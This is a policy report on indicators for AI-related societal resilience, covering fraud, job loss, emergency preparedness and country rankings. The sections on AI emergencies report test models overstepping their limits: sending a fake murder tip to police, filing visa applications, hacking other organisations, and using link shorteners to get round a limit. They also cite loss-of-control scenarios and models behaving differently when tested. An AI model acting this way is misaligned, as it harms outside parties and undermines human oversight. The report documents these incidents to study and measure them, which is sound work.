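Waiting to see which forecasters were right would take far too long. If the true risk were 1.5% a year, there would still be an 86% chance of ten years without such an epidemic, and it would take about 200 quiet years to rule that risk out with the usual 95% confidence. Organisers can instead score forecasters on related questions that resolve soon, such as when a model will pass a given test or how many suppliers will screen by next year. A common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 10% to an event that happened scores 0.81, and one who gave it 70% scores 0.09. Organisers could then give more weight to forecasters with better scores, though a good record on such questions is only indirect evidence of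 skill at forecasting rare catastrophes.

Repeated forecasting rounds would show whether the risk is changing, but only if the questions stay the same. The institute's 2022 tournament had 169 forecasters, and *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that they thought biological risks were less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. The 2025 round asked about an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, which is a different event, so the two rounds can't show a trend. The 2025 questions are worth asking again soon, with the conditions that AI has already met included in the baseline.

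## Indicators for fraud, job loss and AI emergencies

Fraud is common, unlike engineered epidemics, and police forces hold huge numbers of fraud reports, though many victims never report it. Economists have good data on which workers could cope with losing a job, but no reliable way to predict how many jobs AI will eliminate. Most indicators for AI emergencies are still proposals, and so few cases have been measured that an assessor can read all of them.

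### What victims report

The fraud indicator governments usually have is the total losses that victims report. It equals the money people lost multiplied by the share of losses they report. In a hypothetical country, people lose $2 billion in one year and report 10% of it, so the official figure is $200 million. The next year losses fall to $1.5 billion, but banks start refunding only victims who go to the police, and the share reported doubles to 20%. The official figure rises by half, to $300 million, even though losses fell by a quarter. Comparing two countries is just as risky if only one of them has such a refund rule.

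Unreported frauds aren't a random sample either. Some victims are ashamed, some lost too little to bother reporting it, and some never find out they were defrauded, such as a donor to a fake charity.

Surveys can count fraud victims who never reported the crime. A large household survey in England and Wales already covers both reported and unreported fraud. Surveys work well for counting victims but badly for estimating total losses, because a few victims lose so much. For example, if one adult in 20,000 suffered a very large loss and these people accounted for half of all the money stolen, a survey of 10,000 adults would have a 61% chance of including none of them and putting total losses at about half the true figure. It would have a 30% chance of including exactly one, which would make the estimate about 50% too high. Surveys are therefore best for measuring common, small frauds, and bank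 records of disputed transfers are better for large ones.

It is even harder to measure how much fraud involves AI. Someone called by a "grandson" in trouble usually can't tell whether the voice was cloned or was a person imitating him on a bad line, so a national total for AI fraud would be largely victims' guesses. It is safer to count frauds by what the criminal did, such as impersonating a relative, a boss or an official, and have specialists examine a sample of recordings for signs of AI. In July 2025, AISI described its work to track criminal misuse of AI, and a reliable estimate will probably have to come from specialist work like that.

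### Spotting a fake, or not needing to

Researchers measure how well people recognise AI-made voices and images by giving volunteers a mixture of real and fake samples and asking which are which. So far these are one-off experiments, not national statistics. The percentage of fakes caught can mislead on its own, because a volunteer who calls every sample fake catches 100% of them. Results should therefore include the false alarm rate, which is the share of real samples called fake.

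Even a good score at detecting fake calls is less useful than it seems when fakes are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 calls are fake, a person who catches 80% of the fakes and wrongly suspects 10% of genuine callers will raise 10,070 alarms, of which only 80 are right. Most people would start ignoring their suspicions within a week. As with DNA screening software, any result should also give the date of the AI used to make the fakes.

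Checks that don't depend on recognising anyone should last longer. An employee can ring the director back on a number already on file, a family can agree on a code word, and a company can require two people to approve a large payment. The natural indicator is the share of organisations that follow such a rule, but for now this is only a proposal. A questionnaire would overstate the share. Staged calls would measure it better, much like the fake phishing emails that many companies already send their own staff.

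Suppose testers call 200 finance offices and use a cloned voice to ask for an urgent transfer. Thirty offices pay, 50 refuse because the voice sounds odd, and 120 call back to check. The pass rate is 85%, but the 60% callback rate is more useful because a better clone would fool some of the 50 offices that noticed the odd voice. Testers should also record how long genuine payments are delayed, since a company could stop all fraud by blocking every payment.

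Trust in official messages is the hardest fraud indicator to interpret. Surveys have measured trust in government for decades, but trust leads people to obey fake government messages as well as real ones. A more useful test would show people both kinds and ask which they would act on. Suppose 80% of people in one region would act on a real alert and 60% on a fake one, while in another region the figures are 65% and 15%. A trust survey would probably rank the first region higher, even though its people are much easier to defraud. They are also more likely to leave home when a real flood warning arrives, so a ministry needs both numbers. It could also measure how many people know where to check whether a message is genuine.

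### Exposed workers and adaptable workers

A job's *exposure* to AI is roughly the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. AI may make an exposed worker more productive and better paid, so exposure scores are not forecasts of job losses, though people often read them that way. Economists have therefore begun to measure how well workers would manage if they lost their jobs, as well as how exposed they are.

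Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, did this for 356 occupations that cover 95.9% of the American workforce. They took exposure scores from a 2024 study that judged which tasks a model of GPT-4's class could help people do twice as fast. They then built an index of what they call adaptive capacity, meaning workers' ability to change jobs without great loss. (Gandhi and colleagues use the same phrase for a country's long-term policies.) The index has four parts, each of which rests on earlier research into people who lost their jobs:

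| Part | Measure for each occupation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | Typical wealth apart from homes, businesses and vehicles, less unsecured debt | Savings let people keep spending and search longer; there is little sign that they lead to better pay |
| Transferable skills | Similarity to other occupations, giving more weight to large and growing ones | 10 percentage points more transferability goes with 1–4% smaller earnings losses |
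| Age | Share of workers aged 55 or over | Americans aged 55–64 are 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35–44 |
| Local jobs | Density of all jobs in the places where the workers live | Density was among the best predictors of earnings losses in Sweden |

The skills measure is the least obvious. For each occupation it is

T = Σ nⱼ sⱼ (1 + gⱼ) / Σ nⱼ (1 + gⱼ),

where *nⱼ* is the number of people in another occupation *j*, *sⱼ* is how similar its skills are on a scale up to 1, and *gⱼ* is its forecast growth over ten years. If a clerk could move to only two occupations, one with a million workers, similarity 0.8 and 10% growth, and one with three million workers, similarity 0.4 and a 10% decline, T would be 1.96 / 3.8, or about 0.52.

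Manning and Aguirre then convert each part to standard deviations from the average, so that dollars and ages are on one scale. They reverse the sign for age, take the plain average of the four parts, and rank the occupations. A score of 14 means the average worker in that occupation is better placed than 14% of American workers.

The results are mostly reassuring, because workers who are more exposed to AI also tend to have more capacity to adapt (the correlation is 0.50). Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million have above-average adaptive capacity. But 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce, are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. That share would be about 6.25% if exposure and capacity were unrelated.

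| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Receptionists | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Financial analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |

The top three rows contain more than four-fifths of the 6.1 million. The total depends a good deal on the cutoff. Receptionists just miss the bottom quarter, and raising the cutoff from the 25th percentile to the 30th would add them and three smaller occupations, for a total of about 7.4 million. A government that planned retraining places from the 6.1 million figure would have none for receptionists.

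Vulnerable workers are spread fairly evenly, making up between 3.1% and 5.2% of the workforce in nine out of ten metropolitan areas and smaller towns. The highest shares are in college towns and state capitals, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. A programme aimed at particular places would miss most vulnerable workers, so aiming at occupations makes more sense.

### What the worker scores leave out

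Manning and Aguirre say they can't predict who will lose a job, and they list several weaknesses in their method. An occupation's average hides differences between workers, such as how much secretaries have saved. They weighted the four parts equally for simplicity, although some may matter more than others. Their evidence comes from ordinary layoffs, in which most other employers carried on as before. If employers across the economy lay off clerks at once, many clerks will apply for the same jobs in, for example, child care, which will leave child care workers worse off too.

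The skills measure is similarly flawed because a secretary scores higher for having skills similar to a receptionist's, although AI may threaten both jobs. The official growth forecasts could correct for this only to the extent that forecasters anticipated AI's effects. The exposure scores are also out of date, since they measure exposure to GPT-4-class models, not to agents that can finish a day's work on their own.

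Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in early data from detailed American payroll records that employment fell more for young workers in the more exposed occupations, according to the think tank Brookings. Manning and Aguirre's main index gives an occupation a lower capacity score for having many workers over 55 but not for having many under 25, though they also tested versions that include the young. The two are compatible, because younger people may lose jobs more often and still recover faster, but a ministry that looked only at the capacity score could overlook them.

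Checking the scores would take years of records. A study that Manning and Aguirre cite found that displaced workers who moved into more demanding jobs caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, while those who moved into less demanding jobs never did. The share of displaced clerks back in work after six months is easy to collect, but it counts both groups as recovered. Earnings after one, three and seven years would be a better measure, and a country can set up the record-keeping before any large wave of job losses.

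The index covers workers' own resources. Comparing countries would also require data on unemployment insurance and public retraining, which may differ more between countries than savings do.

### Who answers the phone

AI emergencies need a different kind of indicator, because the most important facts are yes-or-no ones about the government. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, found that governments and developers had no common framework for analysing loss-of-control incidents, no agreement on the best warning signs, and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Detection relied mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, which outsiders rarely checked, and models may behave differently in tests than in use.

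Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for such gaps in *AI Emergency Preparedness* by working through three scenarios: an AI system escapes control, a foreign power steals a model, and users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, they examined how the US federal government would detect the emergency and what it could do. In the loss-of-control scenario, some of the company's employees are worried but don't know whom in government to contact. The proposed remedies included a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, a dedicated response unit, written triggers for action, drills, and a clearer division of responsibility between agencies.

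An assessor can turn these proposals into a checklist. Most governments could produce some evidence for every row below, so the quality of the evidence matters more than the number of items ticked.

| Item | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | A department's name in a strategy | A duty officer who answers at night and knows what to do next |
| Legal powers | Emergency laws that might apply | An explicit power to make a developer pause or shut down a system |
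| Incident reporting | Voluntary promises | A duty with a deadline and a penalty |
| Speed of warning | A contact list | Measured hours from the event to someone who can act |
| Plan for a system outside control | A general plan that mentions AI | Written triggers, steps to cut the system off, and a recent exercise |

AI developers' employees warrant a separate indicator. A short anonymous survey could ask them whom outside the company they would tell about an AI emergency, and the indicator would be the share who can name someone.

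The evidence on legal powers in the United States is mixed. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary partnership through which developers may give the government early access to new models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order states that it does not create mandatory licensing. But PBS has reported that Anthropic disabled a new model after a White House security directive. An assessor would want to know which law the directive relied on and whether a less cooperative company could have refused.

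The reporting duty is newer. In October 2026, a White House task force said that AI companies must disclose security incidents involving their models and fix them, as first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The task force's statement contained no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), so the rule falls somewhere between the weak and strong columns.

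### Eighty-one days in Philadelphia

Warning speed is the only item on the list with real measurements. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running a test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and carried out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the tip form, posing as someone who might know something about a killing.

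Anthropic discovered on 28 September that its AI model had sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip. It told the police on 7 October and met them the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to report it. Reporting deadlines are easy to write into law and audit, but requiring companies to report within 24 hours of discovery would have cut the total only from 81 days to 73, because almost all of that time passed before the discovery.

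Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes how the police learned of the tip from Anthropic, then searched their records and found that it had been marked as spam. The safeguards worked, and no detective spent time on it, but the department did not know that an AI system had sent it a false tip. It could test those safeguards with staged tips, provided that it also counted how many genuine tips are marked as spam.

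Another warning took longer than the one in Philadelphia. Aydogan reports that an Anthropic test model also submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form, one in May and 19 in August, and that the company told the department on 8 October. The warning about the May application took at least 130 days. The department processed none of the applications. Anthropic judged that the incidents it found in this review had minimal real-world impact, which seems right, but a slow warning could do far more harm in a worse case. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

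### Counting incidents

Reporting duties will produce new data, but as with near misses, the totals will depend heavily on how hard people look. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs. PBS reports that the review found three in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations. Neither Anthropic nor the organisations had known until that week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so Anthropic's count rose from zero to three without any change in how its models behaved.

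The useful denominator for an incident rate is the number of runs in which a model had the opportunity to cause an incident. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is one in 47,000, but the models could reach the internet only because of a misunderstanding with a contractor, and a model without internet access could hardly have hacked anyone. The rate among runs with that opportunity could be much higher. A single total would also mean very little because the incidents vary in severity. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers behaviour ranging from running commands on someone else's server to using link shorteners to get round a limit.

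Comparing two separate lists of incidents can give an estimate of how many are missing from both, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. If developers report 30 incidents to a regulator, affected organisations report 20, and five incidents are on both lists, then developers reported a quarter of the organisations' incidents. If developers also reported a quarter of all incidents, the true total is about 120, although only 45 are known.

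The method assumes that the lists are independent. Conspicuous incidents tend to appear on both, which makes the estimate too low. The regulator would also have to leave out organisations that learned of an incident only from the developer, as the Philadelphia police did, and match reports across the lists. Anthropic left the organisations' names out of its public account, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is reasonable for a public document, but a regulator would need the names in confidence to estimate how many incidents nobody has reported.

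## What existing country rankings measure

Most governments have collected few of the indicators described so far, so officials who want to compare their country with others will usually turn to a published ranking. Four examples show how much these rankings differ.

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy separate from the university, publishes the *Government AI Readiness Index* (latest edition by Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026). The International Monetary Fund publishes the *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*. Institutes in Beijing led by the AI researcher Yi Zeng produced the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025). *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) covers a much narrower topic, whether societies are prepared for AI systems that might feel pleasure or suffering.

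| Ranking | What its makers set out to measure | Coverage | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index 2025 | How far a government can harness AI to benefit the public | 195 countries | December 2025, corrected January 2026 |
| AI Preparedness Index | How ready an economy is to adopt AI | 174 countries | 2023, with some older data |
| Global Index for AI Safety | How ready a country is to deal with AI safety problems | 40 countries | February 2025 |
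| Sentience Readiness Index | How ready a society is for the possibility of sentient AI | 30 countries and the EU | 2026 |

The second column is a better guide to what each ranking measures than its title. The IMF, for example, uses "preparedness" to mean being ready to adopt AI, while an emergency planner would take it to mean being ready for a disaster.

### What Oxford Insights means by resilience

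Earlier editions of the Oxford Insights index measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The 2025 edition is broader, with 69 indicators in six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. Countries score higher on policy capacity if they have a clear national vision for AI, money to carry it out and international cooperation. Egypt and Serbia score 100 on it, the same as Britain and Australia, while Switzerland scores 39. These scores give some information about AI policy but very little about how capable the Swiss government is.

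The resilience pillar covers how well a government manages the social, economic and environmental problems that come with widespread AI adoption, including how it monitors and prepares for new risks to national safety and security. The regional chapters suggest that countries earn points for things such as having an AI safety institute, belonging to the international network of such institutes, or promising in a national strategy to monitor AI risks.

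The pillar measures something very different from the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to a shock. Kenya, the only member of the institutes' network in sub-Saharan Africa, ranks 18th with a score of 71. Finland, which has large emergency stockpiles and shelters for most of its population, scores 62. Libya, where rival governments control different parts of the country, scores 47.6, the same as Latvia. The scores may fairly reflect how governments are managing the arrival of AI, but they do not show whether forty hospitals could keep working without their records.

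### Telephone lines and tariffs

The IMF index has about 30 indicators in four equally weighted groups: digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation and trade, and regulation. The indicators include telephone lines per 100 people, average tariffs and the reliability of the post. The IMF argues that postal reliability is relevant because it depends on good logistics, digital technology and skilled staff, all of which AI adoption also needs.

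Only a few of the indicators measure things that would help much in a shock, most clearly social protection, retraining and how easily workers can move for a job. Each of these is one of 11 indicators in one of four groups, so each makes up about 2% of the score. Another indicator gives more points to countries where firms set wages individually, although the IMF acknowledges that central bargaining can encourage retraining and protect workers.

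*Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) describes this index as having a "laser focus on resilience". The index's indicators don't support that description, and the IMF itself says the index focuses on adoption.

Some of the data are also old. The index describes 2023, but the IMF's links for several indicators lead to World Economic Forum surveys from 2017 to 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Because many indicators rest on people's perceptions, the IMF advises against using the index to rank countries. In December 2024 it withdrew the overall scores of nine economies that had data for fewer than a quarter of the indicators in at least one group. A missing score doesn't necessarily mean that an economy is poorly prepared. One of the nine was Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

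### Counting institutes and signatures

The *Global Index for AI Safety* comes closest to measuring preparedness for harm, though it mostly counts documents and organisations. Its six pillars contain 12 dimensions, which cover AI safety institutes, laws, policy frameworks, research papers, patents and participation in ten international meetings and statements. It also uses an existing cyber security index and a count of AI incidents. More incidents lower a country's score, so a country could lose points because its journalists report AI failures more thoroughly.

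Counts like these depend heavily on what they include. Argentina took part in none of the ten meetings and statements but ranks 13th of 40, ahead of all the Nordic countries. One of the institutions counted in its favour is a unit that its security ministry set up to use AI against crime. (The Spanish word *seguridad* means both "safety" and "security".) Denmark, which has no institute and took part in none of the meetings or statements, ranks 37th, but it has the highest score in the world on the Oxford Insights resilience pillar.

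The last pillar covers existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Sixty per cent of the score depends on whether the government has a strategy for such risks, and in February 2025 none of the 40 governments had one. The rest comes from an outside body's grades for AI companies. Only American, British and Chinese firms had grades, and the highest was D+. The pillar therefore can't distinguish between the other 37 countries. But the finding that no government had a strategy is probably the most useful result in the index, and it doesn't depend on ranking countries.

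Rost's index relies more on judgment than on counting. Language models scored each country against written criteria, and people then reviewed the scores. Britain came first with 49 out of 100. The Netherlands came 19th with a published score of 32, but repeated runs scored it anywhere from 30 to 50, and the highest of those would have put it above Britain. Rost sensibly recommends reading the broad bands instead of the exact ranks. Few other rankings publish this kind of check, and their scores may be similarly noisy despite looking precise.

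### Adoption and exposure

In the two largest rankings, countries earn most of their points by adopting or governing AI well. Adoption can make a country richer, but it also increases how much a shock could disrupt. The *National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric*, from GCSCC, a cyber security centre at Oxford University, separates attacks by people who use AI, which a country faces even if it adopts no AI, from the weaknesses it takes on by adopting AI systems.

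Richer countries tend to score better on the index and also have more jobs at risk. In the IMF's *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge*, Melina (2024) estimates that AI could endanger 33% of jobs in advanced economies, 24% in emerging ones and 18% in low-income countries.

A country can score higher than another on every pillar of a ranking and still be hit harder when an AI tool fails. In a made-up example, 90% of hospitals in country A rely on the same AI tool, and 40% of those can work without it. In country B, 30% rely on it, and 20% of those can work without it. A has more adoption and better fallbacks, but if the tool fails, 54% of its hospitals stop working (0.9 × 0.6), compared with 24% of B's (0.3 × 0.8). To do as well as B, A would need fallbacks at 73% of the hospitals that use the tool.

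A country's overall score can hide a gap between adoption and resilience. The United Arab Emirates ranks 19th overall in Oxford Insights' index and second in the world on its public sector adoption pillar, with 97 points, but it scores only 43 on resilience, below the world average of 48. Thailand ranks 34th overall, with 86 points on adoption and 37 on resilience.

Adoption doesn't always make a country more vulnerable. Governments can use AI to find flaws in their own systems, as Britain has, and people who work with AI every day may notice sooner when it goes wrong. The effect also depends on the shock, since adoption matters a great deal if a shared AI supplier fails but hardly at all if someone releases a virus. Iida and colleagues broadened their question partly because wider adoption brings larger harms. Gandhi and colleagues start from vulnerability and resilience instead.

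### How much the rankings disagree

Levy Yeyati compared five rankings: the 2023 Oxford Insights index, the IMF's index, Tortoise Media's ranking of commercial strength in AI, Stanford University's ranking of research and notable models, and the OECD's ranking of general digital development. The average correlation between pairs was 0.47, so one score typically explains only about a fifth of the variation in another. When he added AGILE, a governance index from Zeng's group, and the rights-based Global Index on Responsible AI, the average fell to 0.33.

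| Pair of rankings | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Oxford Insights and IMF | 0.93 |
| Tortoise and Stanford | 0.88 |
| IMF and Stanford | 0.32 |
| Tortoise and OECD | 0.05 |
| Responsible AI and Stanford | −0.44 |

The rankings differ even when they are meant to measure the same thing. Their scores for innovation and research had an average correlation of only 0.58. India ranged from 4th to 65th across the seven lists, a gap of 61 places, compared with 31 for China, 30 for Estonia, 12 for Britain and 4 for the United States.

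These gaps somewhat overstate the disagreement, because the lists differ in length. Estonia is 32nd on both lists, which puts it ahead of 51 countries on Tortoise's and four on Stanford's. Most of the 36 countries on Stanford's list are also strong in AI, and correlations tend to be lower among similar countries.

The very high correlation between the Oxford Insights and IMF indices is harder to interpret than the low correlations, because it could mean that both measure readiness well or that both largely measure wealth and good administration. Income per head, together with whether a country is in Latin America or the Caribbean, explained 39% of the variation in the Oxford Insights scores and 43% in the IMF's. The comparison used the 2023 edition of the Oxford Insights index, so it can't show whether the new resilience pillar has made that index more distinctive.

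Levy Yeyati attributes the disagreement among rankings to five things: different definitions of readiness, data that miss informal innovation and non-English sources, slow updates, the same criteria for rich and poor countries, and governments that "invest for the index". He cites anecdotal evidence that several Latin American countries published AI strategies, often in English, partly to be noticed by the people who compile the rankings, even when the strategies had almost no funding. A 2024 Saudi strategy set a target of ranking among the top 15 countries in AI.

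### The case for ranking countries anyway

The makers of these rankings can argue that nobody else offers comparable figures for so many countries. A small state such as Vanuatu may never get a detailed assessment, but the Oxford Insights table shows that its AI policy scores much lower than its infrastructure. Researchers who work from public sources can also cover governments that won't answer questions. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* relies on a survey, so its 2025 scores for AI in central government leave out Germany and the United States, which didn't take part. Public sources have gaps too, though, and Iida and colleagues think limited openness makes China's score too low.

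Rankings also get attention that a technical report would not. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia emerges as regional leader in govt AI services* (2025) reports that the Saudi state news agency publicised the country's first place in its region. Some of this attention must be useful, because a minister embarrassed by a low score has a reason to ask what is wrong. Despite his criticism, Levy Yeyati would keep an index that compares countries as a starting point and add a second, unranked tool that each country could adapt to its own goals.

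Publicity for a ranking does harm when its scores are wrong. Oxford Insights' 2025 index, published in December, ranked China 6th and South Korea 8th, and *Policy Leadership but Infrastructure Falls Short... Korea's AI Readiness Overtaken by China* (Asia Business Daily, 2025) reported growing concern that Korea was falling behind. In January Oxford Insights corrected the scores, which moved Korea to 5th and China to 8th. The Philippines rose to 43rd from 49th, the rank reported in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025). The corrected report still says the country rose seven places, although the rise from the same starting point would now be 13.

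The newspaper's more specific criticism of South Korea held up. South Korea's AI infrastructure rose from 17th to 13th but was still the weakest among the top eight countries. Even with correct scores, comparisons with the previous year were doubtful because Oxford Insights had changed both its question and its method. China's rise from 23rd to 8th could reflect real progress, the new method or better evidence, and the ranks alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

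### Checklist for reading a ranking

1. Find out who made it and whether they have a stake in the result. Oxford Insights, for example, advises some of the governments it ranks.
2. Write down the question the makers set out to answer, and ignore the title.
3. Pick five indicators and ask whether a better score on each would help on the day of a shock.
4. Look for the oldest data, any missing data and any later correction.
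5. Check whether the method has changed before comparing this year's rank with last year's.
6. Read the separate scores before the total, especially where adoption is high and resilience is low.
7. Ignore small gaps between countries unless the makers have shown that the gaps are larger than the noise.

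## Combining indicators into a country assessment

If no published ranking fits its question, a government can build its own assessment. The nearest thing to a template for AI is the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, which Gandhi and colleagues adapted from disaster research. It is a grid whose rows are vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity, with a column for each type of risk. The published version has two columns:

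| | Cyberattack | Chemical or biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on internet services; number and severity of attacks | Hospital beds; population health; crowding; extremist groups |
| Coping capacity | Incident response; security staff; speed of patching | Emergency plans; stockpiles; specially trained medical staff |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; security standards | Screening of DNA orders; long-term health planning |

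A few more vulnerability indicators, such as poverty and how well the state functions, apply to both columns.

To keep the rows from overlapping, Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability more strictly, as the harm a shock would cause if society did nothing about it, but they thought this would be too hard to measure. The choice of rows is also partly a matter of taste. In an earlier version, they used vulnerability, "resilience capital" and "transformation potential" as rows. They now include transformation, meaning lasting changes such as AI tools that find and fix flaws across a whole government, in adaptive capacity.

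An assessor can fill the grid with answers from local officials or outside experts, existing statistics, or a mixture. Officials know the most but have a stake in the result, while outside experts are more independent but know less. Statistics are cheap and easy to compare, though they may measure something slightly different from what the assessor wants to know.

The grid has no column for loss of control. Gandhi and colleagues considered one but thought the definitions were too underdeveloped to assess a society's capacity to deal with it. It is also unclear which country to assess: the one where the developer is based, the one that hosts the data centres, or the one where the harm occurs.

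The gap is easier to fill for companies. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* adapts the framework to firms that deploy AI agents. Its indicators include whether someone can halt an agent mid-task and whether the firm keeps reviewable logs of its agents' actions. A government could count how many of its hospitals and utilities meet both indicators. That would cover agents that go wrong inside an organisation, but not a model that escapes from its developer.

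### The trial on Australia

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, because they knew its AI policy and expected to find good public data. Even so, they had trouble finding recent figures. These are some of the results:

| Indicator | Australia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital beds per 1,000 people | 2.50 | OECD average 4.6 |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 3.2 | OECD average 4.0 |
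| Businesses with at least 10 employees that had a cyberattack | 30.5% | OECD average 19.5% |
| Software developers on GitHub | 1.8 million | 19th in the world |
| Global Cybersecurity Index | "Role-modelling" | The top tier |
| Government entities that met required cyber security practices in 2024 | 15% | None |

The bed figures make Australia look worse than it is. The 2.50 covers only public hospitals, according to *Hospital resources* from AIHW, the government's health statistics agency, while the OECD average includes private ones. In 2015–16, public hospitals had about 61,000 beds and private hospitals 33,100, according to AIHW's *Hospital resources 2015–16* (2017). If the proportions are still similar, Australia has about 3.9 beds per 1,000 people, which is 0.7 below the OECD average instead of 2.1. This correction is rough because the public and private counts use different definitions.

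Even a correct count of available hospital beds would be a weak indicator. The Productivity Commission's *Public hospitals* notes that bed numbers are becoming less important, partly because hospitals now treat some patients at home.

The two cyber security results at the bottom of the table can both be true because they measure different things. The top-tier rating comes from a United Nations agency that looks mainly at laws, institutions and plans. The 15% concerns practice. It is the share of federal entities that had reached "Maturity Level 2" on all of the Essential Eight, the Australian Signals Directorate's list of basic protections, according to the directorate's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2024* (2024). Most of the data came from a survey in which entities reported on themselves, so the true share could be lower.

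The trend is harder to interpret than the level. GovTech Review's *Cybersecurity in federal agencies improving but more work needed* puts the share at 25% in 2023, 15% in 2024 and 22% in 2025. IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift* reports that the fall came after the directorate tightened the requirements in November 2023. A yearly index that included this figure would have shown Australia becoming less prepared just as it raised its standards.

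Gandhi and colleagues gave Australia no overall score, and they had no standard or comparable data from other countries to judge one against. Many of their sources were rankings, including the health security index that fills much of the biological column. A country ranked 15th in the world could still be badly prepared if every country is.

They did conclude that Australia could improve in four areas: stockpiles and supply chains for health emergencies; controls on buying dangerous biological and chemical materials, along with training to respond to attacks; security practices across government; and the cyber workforce. Much of the evidence doesn't depend on comparing Australia with other countries. Australia did not require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The defence force's health command had run no course on chemical and biological incidents since 2012, and only two of six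 hospitals in a Queensland survey had trained for one in the previous year. 85% of government entities missed the government's own security requirements. For a first assessment, a list of gaps like these may be more useful than a score.

The trial also shows that a grid can miss something its makers know about. None of Gandhi and colleagues' indicators measures Australia's dependence on foreign technology companies, although they describe that dependence and mention that the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 cost the country more than A$1 billion.

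### Putting beds and percentages on one scale

A government that wants a single score first has to make its indicators comparable. For example, one cell of the Australian grid contains a B−, the grade Anthropic's model Claude gave the country's plan for chemical and biological incidents after comparing it with a NATO standard. Averaging that grade with 2.50 beds requires deciding how much each is worth.

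The usual method is to convert every indicator to a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (value − worst) / (best − worst),

where "worst" and "best" are the worst and best values among the countries compared. This also works when lower is better, as with infant deaths, because "worst" is then the highest number. Another method is to divide by a reference value, such as the OECD average. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) warns that one extreme value can distort the first method. Australia's beds show by how much, with made-up values for the other countries:

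| Method | Score with 2.50 beds | Score with 3.9 beds |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the OECD average (4.6) | 54 | 85 |
| Worst country 1 bed, best country 5 | 38 | 73 |
| Worst country 1 bed, best country 13 | 13 | 24 |

The same hospitals can score anything from 13 to 85, depending on which beds the assessor counts and which other countries are in the table.

Scoring countries against each other also means that one country's score can fall because another improved. It would be better to fix both ends of the scale in advance, for example with 100 meaning that the country meets its standard and 0 that the service would collapse. A score of 70 could then be interpreted without comparing it to other countries' scores, but only if ministers have set a standard.

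### Two ways to average

Once the indicators are on the same scale, the assessor gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The *arithmetic mean* multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results:

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃.

The *geometric mean* raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × s₃^w₃.

With equal weights, that is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. Suppose two countries have these scores for defending hospitals against cyberattack:

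| | Keeping attackers out | Spotting them | Restoring records | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 90 | 30 | 70 | 62 |
| Country B | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 |

A is ahead on the arithmetic mean and B on the geometric mean, which penalises uneven scores. If A's score for restoring records were below 24, B would be ahead on both, and if it were above 39, A would be ahead on both. Between those values, the ranking depends on the choice of mean.

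The right way to combine indicators depends on whether a strong area can make up for a weak one in a real shock. Doctors' reports and wastewater monitoring both detect outbreaks, so being very good at one can make up for being mediocre at the other, and an arithmetic mean is fair. But stockpiled vaccines are useless without nurses to give them, so in cases like this the lowest score matters most.

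Many cases lie between these. Country A is good at keeping attackers out, so it rarely has to restore records, but that skill doesn't help the hospitals where an attack succeeds. The geometric mean suits these cases reasonably well because harm is often a product of factors, such as the number of successful attacks and the days each one closes a ward.

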